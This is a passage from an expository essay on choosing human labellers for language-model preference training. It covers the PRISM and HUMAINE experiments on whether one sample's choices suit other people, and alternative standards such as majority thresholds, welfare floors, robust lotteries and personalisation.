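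| Labellers' role | Whom to recruit | What disagreement means | What efficiency for the pool means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Someone has misjudged what the designers want | Very little, since only the designers' preference counts |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Someone is wrong | Very little, since there is one right answer |
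| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of what others think | The community may be divided | An estimate for users, if the labellers report their own preferences |
| Authority to decide | A random or representative group | People want different things | The group would not unanimously choose a rival |

Coyne places InstructGPT mainly in the first row, because its researchers screened labellers for agreement with themselves and wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. If that is the aim, an unrepresentative pool is not a defect and the reply succeeds, but Pareto efficiency is the wrong test. Suppose the designers prefer A to B, and each of 40 labellers independently matches the designers' choice 75% of the time. All 40 will choose A only about once in 100,000 comparisons, so B will nearly always survive a Pareto check, even though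 the only preference that matters is for A. A majority vote would almost always pick A. The same problem affects questions of fact, where an answer with the wrong dose would survive the Pareto check if a single labeller misread it.

When a developer wants to learn what a community thinks, hiring people who are good at predicting what others want can only partly replace a representative sample. Ouyang and colleagues looked for labellers who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. However, the better labellers are at predicting what most users prefer, the less their unanimity shows about dissent among users. If 52% of users prefer answer A to answer B, and the developer asks 40 excellent judges which answer most users would prefer, all 40 will say A. A then dominates B within the pool, although 48% of users prefer B.

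The reply fails in the last row, because labellers who decide on behalf of the public have to represent it. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, and adds that the developer probably also has to agree to follow its decisions. Screening labellers for agreement with the designers would make them unrepresentative. Suppose 70% of applicants share the designers' tastes and match their choices 80% of the time, while the other 30% match them 65% of the time. If the developer gives everyone 100 test questions and accepts only those who match on at least 75, the second group will make up about 1% of the pool.

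Screening may not have had such a strong effect in practice. The screened InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while the held-out labellers, who took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. If screening had removed most people with unusual tastes, the screened group should have agreed more often. But these figures only measure agreement among labellers, and the screened group may still have been closer to the researchers in their judgments.

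Even a properly chosen legislature would need more than the Pareto standard, because it would settle very few disputes if it could reject an option only when every member was willing to replace it with the same alternative. Coyne notes that majority rule is the usual way to settle disagreements, though some philosophers object to it.

Real projects often mix these roles. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a labeller could take this as a request for the company's view, the community's or their own. If labellers read it differently, a Pareto check would treat one person's guess about company policy and another's personal taste as the same kind of objective. Coyne also warns against presenting labels as the judgement of independent people when the designers have kept control of the result, because this makes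 the designers seem less responsible than they are. Calling a model efficient "for people" would carry that risk if the labellers had been screened for agreement with the company.

Coyne proposes splitting labelling into separate tasks. Experts would check facts, a sample of the community would judge what is offensive, the designers would set the tone, and a representative group would decide how to handle political controversies. A Pareto check would then make sense for only some of these tasks. But users receive a single answer, and the most accurate version may offend more people, so someone has to decide how much each task counts. Coyne leaves that question open, and suggests that developers first ask whether it should be settled by the designers, by evidence or by representatives of the public.

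## Experiments on whether one sample's choice serves other people

An unrepresentative pool misleads a developer only if its members want different things from other users. Researchers have tested this by using some people's ratings to choose or train a model, and then measuring how well that model suits other people.

### How PRISM collected its ratings

The most direct test uses PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings in which Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent labels. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues used Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for online studies, to recruit 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. The 21 language models they rated date from 2023 and are now obsolete, but the sampling is still unusual. The participants include UK and US samples of roughly 300 people each, matched to the census by age, gender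 and ethnicity, although some skew remained.

Most participants held about six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on something connected with their values, and two on something controversial. Up to four randomly chosen models answered each opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

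### Putting a sample in the seat of power

Kirk and colleagues wanted to know how the choice of labellers affects users who have no say. The ideal experiment, they write, would train a separate model on each sample's feedback. They used a cheaper substitute, in which a sample picks its favourite existing model and everyone else has to use it:

1. Draw a sample of US participants to put "in the seat of power". Four schemes draw 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the census-matched sample. Three others draw 100 people who are all male, all white, or all aged 45 or over.
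2. Average the sample's ratings of each model, and pick the model with the highest average.
3. Impose that model on a wider population, which may be all US participants or only those who are not male, not white, or under 45. Measure the population's welfare by its average rating of the model, or by how often its members rated the model highest when it was among those on offer.
4. Repeat with many samples to get a distribution of welfare for each scheme.

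They compared these distributions by first-order stochastic dominance. One scheme dominates another in this sense if it is at least as likely to reach each level of welfare, and more likely to reach at least one. This compares probabilities over repeated samples, so unlike Pareto dominance, it doesn't imply that nobody is worse off.

Smaller samples were more likely to pick a model with low average welfare. One reason is that each participant rated only some of the 21 models, so in a sample of ten, each model's average comes from about six people. With so few ratings, the model with the highest average may have come first partly by chance (the winner's curse). Samples from a single group also tended to choose worse for people outside it. A sample of 100 men chose worse for US participants as a whole than a representative sample of 100 people.

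A less expected result was that samples of 100 white people appeared to do better than representative samples of 100 for the average welfare of all US participants, but worse for participants who were not white. Both can be true because an average can rise while a minority loses. But a large enough representative sample would nearly always find the model with the highest average rating in the population, and no other sample could beat that. The white samples can only have done better because a representative sample of 100 sometimes picks the wrong model. A larger representative sample should remove their advantage, though it wouldn't necessarily help non-white participants, who may prefer a different model from the one with the highest average rating.

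No model was most people's favourite. The most popular one in the US had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared beside three random rivals. That is well above the 25% expected if all four were equally good, but participants still preferred another model more than half the time. The top model's chance of beating all 20 rivals at once can only be lower.

The UK results were similar, but in both countries Kirk and colleagues drew the people who chose the model from the same participants whose welfare they then measured. A hundred random draws from 300 people, with repeats allowed, include about 85 different people. Any ratings that were high by chance and helped a model win therefore also raised its welfare score. When men choose for people who are not men, there is no such overlap, but the representative sample includes some of those people, which gives it an unfair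 advantage in the comparison.

Participants also chose their own topics. Older people talked more about elections and travel, for example, and women and non-binary people talked more about gender. A sample of men might choose badly for women because the two groups like different answers or because they ask about different things. Kirk and colleagues note that the experiment can't separate these explanations. Other evidence from PRISM suggests that tastes differ. In 40 cases, at least two people happened to rate the same answer to the same message, and their highest and lowest ratings were 35 points apart on average. When one person rated duplicate answers to a message, the average gap was 6 points. Many of these messages were greetings, so the figures may not apply to more serious questions.

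### Rankings from samples of 100

Kirk and colleagues also ranked the models by how often each beat the others, using 1,246 participants with a balanced mix of conversations. They then drew smaller samples at random, 1,000 times for each size, and ranked the models again. The amount of data behind each ranking falls quickly:

| Participants | People who rated a given model | People who compared a given pair |
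|---|---|---|
| 1,246 | 791 | 158 |
| 500 | 317 | 64 |
| 100 | 63 | 13 |
| 50 | 32 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 1 |

With samples of 100, support was spread fairly evenly among the top ten models, so the winner depended heavily on who was sampled. With very small samples, almost any model could rank highly.

This instability makes some of the reported differences between regions hard to interpret. Mistral 7B rose seven places among African participants, and a small Llama model fell seven places among Asian participants. But PRISM has only 118 participants from Africa and 60 from Asia, and samples of that size could produce large shifts even if every region had the same preferences.

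The ranking also differed from the one produced by Arena's voters. On the 14 models that appear in both datasets, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and open models such as Zephyr did better. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may be due to the topics rather than the people. PRISM participants mostly discussed values and controversies, while Arena's voters asked more about coding and other practical tasks.

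### HUMAINE and the effect of age

HUMAINE, a later project run by Prolific itself, had enough participants to compare groups more reliably. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports that 23,404 people in the UK and the US evaluated 28 models. The researchers recruited separately for 22 overlapping groups, defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation within each country. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns. They then picked the better model overall or declared a tie, and answered four narrower questions. The researchers scored the models with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that allows for ties and adjusts each model's score by group, and reweighted the results to match the census.

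Preferences differed most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Some of these differences are noise, since many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. But noise should affect all three characteristics about equally, so the larger effect of age is probably real.

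The leading model seems to have changed much less often than the rest of the ranking. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best overall, and it ranked first among older people in both countries. The clearest exception was Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, which came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among British people of that age, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 or over. Tom's Guide's *27 AI models were ranked by the public and ChatGPT came 8th* reported that Gemini led in "almost every filter" in an earlier release with 27 models. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, the company's own account of that release, concluded that the differences between groups were real but not large enough to change the top of the ranking fundamentally. VentureBeat reported a similar result for a later round with 26,000 people. Gemini 3 Pro did consistently well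 across the 22 groups, although Prolific's chief executive said that some small subgroups preferred other models.

This is fairly good evidence that a popular model can appeal to many kinds of people. However, the statistical method may make groups look more alike than they are, because it pulls each group's adjustments towards zero unless the data strongly support a difference. That is sensible here because each group made only 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons across the 378 possible pairs of 28 models, an average of five to seven per pair. The method also assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics simply add up, so it could miss a preference found only among, say, older Hispanic Republicans.

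HUMAINE also provides a real example of an elimination that does not carry over to other people. Suppose a developer had surveyed only Americans and Britons aged 55 or over, and had compared the models by their scores in each group. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in both groups, so it would have dominated the other 27 models, including Magistral. Adding Americans aged 18 to 34 puts Magistral back in the Pareto set, because it is that group's first choice, but recruiting thousands more people aged 55 or over would not have corrected the mistake.

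### Reward models tested on new people

Other researchers train a reward model on some people's choices and test how well it predicts the choices of others, which is closer to how developers use labels. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, divided PRISM's participants at random into two halves of 643. They trained several reward models on the first half, then measured how often each one predicted which of two answers a person preferred:

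| Reward model | People in the training data | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Existing model, not trained on PRISM | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| One reward for everyone | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| VPL | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 70.8% | 59.0% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% |

The second row is closest to ordinary RLHF. A single reward model did three percentage points worse on new people. Part of that gap may be because the second half was harder to predict, since the existing model, which had not been trained on either half, also did 1.5 points worse on the second.

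VPL, PAL and LoRe fit a separate reward to each person. PAL predicted the people in its training data 6.8 points better than the single reward model did, but it predicted new people 2 points worse. Most of what it had learned about individuals was specific to the pool. LoRe avoided this by learning a few shared reward functions from the first half and giving each person their own mix of them. However, all three methods used about four labelled examples from each new person before the test. LoRe's 71% therefore shows that a pool can help a developer learn quickly about someone who gives feedback, but it doesn't apply to users who never give any.

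The gap nearly disappeared in a second dataset, in which people compared summaries of Reddit posts. With 20 labellers in each half and 150 examples from each person in the training half, the single reward model was right 63.2% of the time for those people and 64.3% for new ones. These labellers had all worked on OpenAI's summarisation project, so they probably had more in common than PRISM's participants did.

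*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) sorted PRISM participants by their dominant type of preference and found a similar mix of types in the half used for training and the half held out. Any random split of one pool should produce this result, though, because the kinds of people missing from the pool are missing from both halves. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) has the same limitation because it also splits PRISM into equal halves.

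Filtering can make the tested people even less typical. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) trains and tests on different people, with 280 for training and 378 for testing from PRISM, and 23 and 89 from Arena. But the Arena data began with 13,383 users, and the filter kept only 131 whose data were good enough and suitable for studying personal preferences.

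### Training on one group's feedback

Researchers have since carried out part of the experiment that Kirk and colleagues considered ideal. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) describes language models that were each trained on feedback from one group. Models trained on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' feedback scored 0.046 higher on it than those trained on Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant, and each was confined to the quality that the group had rated. For instance, training on women's toxicity ratings did not noticeably change emotional awareness. Because the researchers measured how the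 models behaved, not how people outside each group would have rated them, the results do not show whether anyone was worse off.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the effects on others, using personas instead of people. Each persona stands for a demographic group, such as elderly men of a particular social category in China. For each of two models, the researchers picked the five personas that the model matched worst, trained the model to match them better, and checked what happened to the other 58. The average side effect was not statistically significant for either model. But in Bielik, a Polish model, the five worst-matched personas were all American before the training and all elderly and Chinese afterwards. The misalignment score for one of these Chinese personas rose by 251%, a harm that a developer who looked only at the average would have missed.

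### A split-half test for Pareto sets

These experiments measured average welfare, rankings, prediction accuracy or model behaviour. None computed a Pareto set from one sample of people and checked it on another. Feurer and colleagues ran a similar check, but not on people's preferences. A test with labellers could work as follows:

1. Ask everyone to rate the same candidates on the same prompts.
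2. Divide the people into two halves at random.
3. Compute the Pareto set from the first half's ratings. For each eliminated candidate, list the rivals that dominate it.
4. Count an elimination as overturned if, for every rival on its list, someone in the second half prefers the eliminated candidate.
5. Repeat with many random splits and with pools of different sizes.

The share of overturned eliminations would directly measure what the developer wants to know, but it would be easy to misread. Suppose each half has 20 people, and all 20 in the first half prefer A to B. If every share of dissenters from 0% to 100% was equally likely beforehand, the probability that everyone in the second half also prefers A is 21/41, or about 51%, so the second half would overturn about 49% of such eliminations. With 300 people in each half, the figure would still be about 50%. Unanimity among 300 people suggests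 that dissent is rarer, but a second half of 300 has more chances to include a dissenter. Researchers should therefore also report how many people in the second half disagree. One dissenter among 300 overturns an elimination just as 150 do, but only the larger number suggests that the developer discarded something many users want.

Some eliminations would fail because people rate inconsistently, not because the second half has different preferences. To separate the two causes, researchers could ask the first half to rate everything again and count how many eliminations the new ratings overturn. If the second half's ratings overturn many more, the excess is due to differences between people.

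Existing data allow only rough versions of this test. The average PRISM participant rated 14 of the 21 models, and HUMAINE's participants compared two models at a time, so neither dataset contains anyone's complete ranking. Both could support a test with group averages, as long as researchers analysed each half separately, because HUMAINE's usual method would make the two halves' estimates more similar. Everyone in DICES-350 judged the same conversations, as the test requires, but these are not rival answers to the same prompt. The preference vectors that Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted to Community Alignment would provide a complete ranking for each person, though only under the linear model's assumptions.

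A random split would not detect coverage error, and PRISM and HUMAINE both recruited only people who take part in paid online studies. To test for it, researchers would need a third group, equal in size to the second half, from another source, such as a random sample of a product's users. If the third group overturned 60% of the eliminations and the second half overturned 45%, the extra 15 percentage points would suggest that the pool's source matters as well as its size.

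## Other standards and what each can guarantee

A realistic sample can't show that one answer dominates another for a whole population, but it can better support claims based on several other standards. Each of these standards requires a judgement that the Pareto standard doesn't, such as how many dissenters to accept or how much a person may lose.

### Majority thresholds

The simplest change is to eliminate answer B when a large enough share of users prefer answer A. Kim and colleagues call an answer δ-dominated if at least a share δ of people prefer the same alternative to it. If δ is 100% and nobody is indifferent, this is ordinary dominance.

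Suppose a developer sets the threshold at 90%. The developer chooses A using one set of labellers, then asks 400 different labellers, randomly sampled from users, to compare A with B. If 376 of them (94%) prefer A, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all users who prefer A runs from about 91% to 96%. The whole interval is above 90%, so the developer can discard B and report the interval. Under the Pareto standard, the developer would have had to keep B because of the 24 dissenters.

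The threshold makes comparisons possible again in large pools. If 95% of users prefer A, a random sample of 400 will be unanimous only about once in 800 million attempts, but the interval will lie above 90% about 97% of the time. The threshold doesn't help when opinion is more evenly divided, because a 60–40 split eliminates neither answer.

This standard still allows up to 10% of users to be worse off with A. For a system with a billion users, that is 100 million people, and they may be the same people each time the developer replaces one model with another. The threshold also does not account for how much each person gains or loses. The college chatbot that stopped mentioning the Pell Grant could pass a 90% threshold if fewer than 10% of its users needed the money.

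Thresholds below 100% can even eliminate every candidate. Take ten answers and ten groups of equal size. Group 1 ranks the answers in order from 1 to 10. Group 2 ranks them from 2 to 10 and puts answer 1 last, group 3 ranks them from 3 to 10 and then puts 1 and 2 last, and so on. Then 90% of people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, 90% prefer answer 2 to answer 3, and so on through answers 9 and 10, while 90% also prefer answer 10 to answer 1.

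At a 90% threshold, such a cycle needs at least ten answers. No one's ranking is circular, so everyone must disagree with at least one step of the cycle. If there were only nine steps and at most 10% of people disagreed with each, at least 10% would disagree with none, which is impossible. By the same reasoning, a developer with 100 candidate answers needs a threshold above 99% to be certain that at least one will survive.

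### Welfare floors

A welfare floor is the minimum benefit that a chosen candidate must give each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues build floors into their linear model, in which a person's welfare depends on how well the model's impact matches that person's preferences. Their method, harm-bounded alignment, chooses the impact with the highest total welfare among those that meet every labeller's floor.

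Recall the three people who give formality weights of 3, −1 and −1. If every question has one formal and one informal answer, a unit apart in formality, the method gives these results:

| Floor for each person | How often the model answers formally | Welfare of the three people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 0.3, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 50% | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

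Choosing answers at random gives everyone a welfare of zero, so a floor of zero means the model can't leave anyone worse off than random choice would. Here, only choosing at random meets this floor. A developer could instead let each person lose up to, say, 5% of the most they could have gained under any model.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the result is the same as maximising a weighted total, with extra weight for some of the people whose welfare is exactly at the floor. If everyone's original weight is above zero, the result is therefore Pareto efficient for the pool.

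They tested several welfare floors on the 2,387 people in Community Alignment. Nobody fell below the chosen floor, but average welfare dropped as the floor rose towards zero. A few people whose floors were hard to meet accounted for the drop, and removing one of them from the data would have benefited everyone else.

Some of these people's preferences may have been badly estimated, and a floor protects a mistaken estimate as firmly as a real preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how much each person's inclusion affected everyone else, using two separate halves of each person's choices, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39.

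They also prove a guarantee for people outside the pool, but it covers only average welfare. If a developer draws N people at random and picks the impact with the highest average welfare for them, without floors, the expected gap between this choice and the best choice for the whole population is at most a constant divided by √N. Quadrupling the number of labellers therefore halves the bound. The bound does not guarantee that any particular user outside the pool will be above a floor.

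### How many unseen users fall below the floor

The scenario approach, a method from control engineering, can limit how many users fall below their floors. Marco Campi and Simone Garatti proved its central result in 2008. For a developer who draws 1,000 users at random and describes answers by 15 features, the reasoning is as follows:

1. The developer chooses the best impact that meets all 1,000 floors. An impact consists of 15 numbers, one for each feature, so the problem has 15 decision variables.
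2. In a convex problem with 15 variables, at most 15 of the floors hold the solution in place. Dropping any of the others would leave the solution unchanged.
3. Imagine drawing one more user. The chosen impact can break this person's floor only if including them would have changed the solution. They would then be one of the 15 or fewer people, out of 1,001, who hold the new solution in place.
4. The extra person is no more likely than anyone else to be one of those people. The probability is therefore at most 15/1,001, or about 1.5%.

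That figure is an average over all the samples the developer might have drawn. For a limit that holds with 95% confidence, let ε be the share of users whose floor the solution breaks, d the number of variables and N the number of people. The limit is the value of ε at which the probability of getting at most d − 1 such people in N random draws is 5%:

Σ (from i = 0 to d − 1) C(N, i) × ε^i × (1 − ε)^(N − i) = 0.05.

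Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from N. With one variable, the formula reduces to (1 − ε)^N = 0.05, the same equation that gave the upper bound on dissent for a unanimous pool. More variables weaken the guarantee, because the developer has more ways to fit the solution to the sample:

| Users drawn at random | Limit with 15 features | Limit with 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 49% | None |
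| 100 | 21% | Practically none |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.2% |

The result requires convexity, which means that a blend of two possible impacts must also be possible, and a blend of two impacts that meet someone's floor must also meet it. The linear model satisfies both conditions, but a search over a neural network's weights generally doesn't. The result also requires feasibility, which means that for any group of people the developer might draw, some impact must meet all their floors. Floors at or below zero are always feasible because random choice meets them. Finally, the developer must draw people independently and at random from the users, and know their preferences exactly.

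Harm-bounded alignment breaks one further condition, because it calculates the total to maximise from the same people whose floors it protects. Step 2 then fails because dropping someone changes both the goal and the floors. A developer could fix this by using one random group to set the goal and another to set the floors.

The limit applies to how many users fall below their floor, not how far below they fall or who they are. For a system with a billion users, 2.2% is 22 million people, and they might all need the same thing. A low percentage can also be meaningless if the floors are set too low, since even a model that answers at random never falls below a floor of zero.

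Testing a finished model on held-out people avoids the convexity assumption. If 1,000 randomly drawn users who played no part in choosing the model are all above their floors, the rule of three puts the share of all users below theirs at no more than about 0.3%. But this requires twice as many people, and the test will often find some users below their floors.

### Total welfare and the worst-off group

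A developer who wants a single winner can maximise total welfare or the score of the worst-off group. Both are fixed overall scores, so the earlier guarantees for such scores apply.

Adding up welfare requires a common scale, which choices between answers do not provide. When a developer fits a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, people who choose more consistently get longer preference vectors. Two labellers may care equally about concise answers, but the one who reads more carefully, and so chooses more consistently, will have more influence on the total. Giving everyone's vector the same length would remove this advantage, but it would also remove any real difference in how much people care.

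Labellers may also exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under ordinary RLHF with noisy labels, a labeller can always pull the model further in their direction by making choices that express a stronger preference than they have.

Judging a model by its worst-off group stops a large group's gains from outweighing a small group's losses, but it makes the choice of model depend on the noisiest scores. Suppose a model satisfies exactly 80% of the people in each of ten groups. The lowest group score will average about 51% if the developer asks five people from each group, and about 74% if it asks 100. When the samples differ in size, the lowest score will often come from the smallest one, so a few people's ratings may decide which model everyone gets.

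### Robust lotteries

In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a compromise between pooling everyone's votes and looking only at the worst-off group. A lottery assigns each model a probability of being used. It is maximal if, when a model drawn from it is compared with any other model, voters are at least as likely to prefer the drawn one. Such a lottery always exists, even if majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

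However, a lottery that is unbeatable in the pooled votes may do badly in one group. In an example that Khalaf and colleagues use, English and Spanish speakers compare three models:

| Comparison | English speakers who prefer the first | Spanish speakers who prefer the first |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 against model 2 | 80% | 80% |
| Model 2 against model 3 | 80% | 80% |
| Model 1 against model 3 | 80% | 20% |

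If English speakers cast 60% of the votes, model 1 beats both rivals overall, so the maximal lottery always uses it, even though 80% of Spanish speakers would prefer model 3 to model 1. With the same numbers, the robust lottery uses model 1 two-thirds of the time and model 2 one-third of the time. Its lowest win rate against any rival in either group is 40%, compared with 20% for the maximal lottery.

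The developer sets a number ρ between 0 and 1 to choose how much to protect the worst-off group. The method then picks the lottery with the best worst-case result over every way of moving up to a share ρ of the total weight between groups. Setting ρ to 0 gives the ordinary maximal lottery, and setting it to 1 gives the worst-off group full protection. The calculation is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The method never uses a model if another model does better against every opponent in every group, so it still satisfies a form of dominance.

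Khalaf and colleagues prove that if the votes are a random sample, the lottery does nearly as well as the best lottery for the population's true mix of groups. With four groups and 37,109 independent votes, its expected win rate against any rival would be at least about 45%, compared with 50% for the best lottery. This guarantee allows for errors in the estimated size of each group but assumes the developer knows each group's preferences exactly.

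They tested the method on 37,109 Arena votes between 23 models, with voters grouped by whether they wrote in English, Polish, Russian or Chinese. The ordinary maximal lottery used only Gemini 2.5 Pro. With full protection, the lottery also used DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On the 20% of votes set aside for testing, more protection raised the win rate in the worst-off group and slightly lowered it in the best-off groups. The gap between the lottery's results on the original votes and on the test votes also shrank, from about 6 percentage points to 2.

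However, the evaluation held out votes rather than people, so one Arena user may have contributed to both sets. Some of the differences between languages also rest on very little data. The pair of models on which the languages differed most had 54 votes from English prompts but only 5 from Chinese ones, and five votes can easily misrepresent the wider preference.

The drawback for users is that the model they get depends partly on luck. A 40% win rate is an average over draws and over people, so someone who strongly dislikes one of the models will still get it some of the time.

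### Answers in proportion to their support

Kim and colleagues also use probabilities, but they want the model to give each answer about as often as people rank it first. If 30% of people rank an answer first, the model should give it about 30% of the time.

Pairwise comparisons don't reveal how many people rank an answer first, but they do set a limit. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 55% prefer B to C. Everyone whose favourite is A must prefer it to C, so at most 60% can have A as their favourite. The method finds this limit for every answer and makes the probabilities proportional to the limits:

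| Answer | Lowest share against any rival | Probability of giving it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 46% |
| B | 30% | 23% |
| C | 40% | 31% |

The limits add up to 1.3, so each answer's probability is its limit divided by 1.3. Since no answer's true share of first choices can exceed its limit, every answer gets at least 1/1.3, or 77%, of its proportional share. The method also respects unanimity, because if everyone prefers A to B, the limit for B is zero and the model never gives B.

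The guarantee can be weak when there are many answers. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based only on pairwise comparisons can guarantee more than 2/M of the proportional share in every population, where M is the number of answers. For 20 answers, the limit is 10% of that share.

The guarantee also assumes that the developer knows exactly what share of people prefer each answer to each other answer. With a random sample, the developer could use the upper end of a confidence interval for each share. The limits would then still be valid for the population, as long as every interval contained the true share. But the limits would add up to more, so the guaranteed fraction would be smaller.

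In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the method gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share on average. RLHF and the maximal lottery gave no chance to at least one film that some people ranked first. Proportionality made the method's choices less popular overall. On average, 60% of people preferred its choice to a random film, compared with 78% for RLHF.

The results for language models were less clear. In one test, GPT-4.1 compared answers on behalf of two groups that wanted different levels of expertise. The method gave the worse-served group 14% of its proportional share, barely more than the 13% from a standard training method. Kim and colleagues attribute the weak effect partly to errors in how GPT-4.1 classified the answers.

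Perfect proportionality would mean letting a randomly chosen person decide each time. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated that, for the people in Community Alignment, this would produce 26% less total welfare than the best possible model. Proportionality is also a poor rule for questions with a right answer. If 5% of people favoured an answer with the wrong dose of a medicine, a proportional model would give that answer to one patient in twenty.

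### Letting users choose

A Pareto set that includes 94 of 100 candidates is nearly useless to a developer who has to pick one. But if each user can have a different model, users can choose from the set, and its size becomes an advantage because more people are likely to find a model they like.

A developer building a menu should also be slower to eliminate candidates than one looking for a single winner. Including a bad candidate does little harm if nobody has to choose it, but leaving out a candidate may deprive some users of their favourite. The three labellers would have produced a bad menu, because they eliminated the favourite of 997 other people.

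Users can't try out 94 models, so the developer needs a quick way to match people to candidates. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, propose a method that learns a few typical preferences, called prototypes, and treats each person as a blend of them. In one version, a prototype is an ideal point in a space of possible answers, and people prefer answers closer to their own ideal point. The method has two stages:

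1. Learn the space and the prototypes from everybody's comparisons, together with each labeller's blend. A blend is a set of nonnegative weights that add up to 1.
2. When a new user arrives, keep the space and the prototypes fixed. Ask for a few comparisons and find the weights that best predict them.

With two prototypes, the second stage only has to learn how much the new user leans towards each. Before the user has compared anything, the developer can start from the average blend.

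Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simple version of the method. Let D be the number of values used to represent an answer, K the number of prototypes, N the number of people in the training data and m the number of comparisons from each person. Compared with the best possible space and prototypes and perfect knowledge of each new user's blend, the extra prediction error grows no faster than

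√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/m),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The term on the left is the error in the shared parts, and the one on the right is the error in the new user's blend. If K is small, a few comparisons may be enough for the blend. The shared parts are much more demanding: if D is 1,000, D² is a million, so the formula promises little unless N is larger than that. The guarantee is also an average over new users from the same population as the training data, so it allows large errors for rare kinds of people.

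In the main test, PAL predicted 92.8% of the choices of people in its training data and 91.6% of the choices of new people, after ten comparisons from each. A rival personalised method scored 91% and 55%. But the task was unusually easy because preferences depended only on length, with most people preferring longer summaries and the rest shorter ones. In the more realistic PRISM test by Bose and colleagues, PAL did slightly worse on new people than a single reward model for everyone.

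The method also can't represent anyone who is not a blend of the prototypes, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If the prototypes differ only in the response length they prefer, no blend of them describes a blind user who needs a particular layout, however many comparisons that user makes.

Even perfect personalisation doesn't help when one decision applies to everyone. A donated kidney can go to only one patient, whatever rule each member of the public would have chosen. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison, the people at risk include many who never used the chatbot, so the developer can't let each user decide whether it should answer. Decisions like these need a single rule, and choosing that rule requires a judgement about whose losses are acceptable.

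### People who could not be sampled

Coverage error affects all of these guarantees. If the developer can recruit only 40% of its users, as in the earlier example, the threshold example's interval widens from 91%–96% to 36%–98% for all users, and the scenario approach's limit rises from 2.2% to 60.9%.

The other methods are also limited by who supplies the data. A robust lottery gives more weight to groups already in the data, but it can't add a missing group. If everyone who supports an answer is outside the pool, a proportional model doesn't guarantee that answer any share. PAL can learn from new users once they arrive, but people who can't use the product will never supply the comparisons it needs.

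A developer can narrow these ranges only by assuming something about the missing people. If support for A among them is within 10 percentage points of support among the rest, coverage error is at most 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, and at least 85% of all users prefer A. To check that assumption, the developer would have to reach some of the people it has been unable to recruit.
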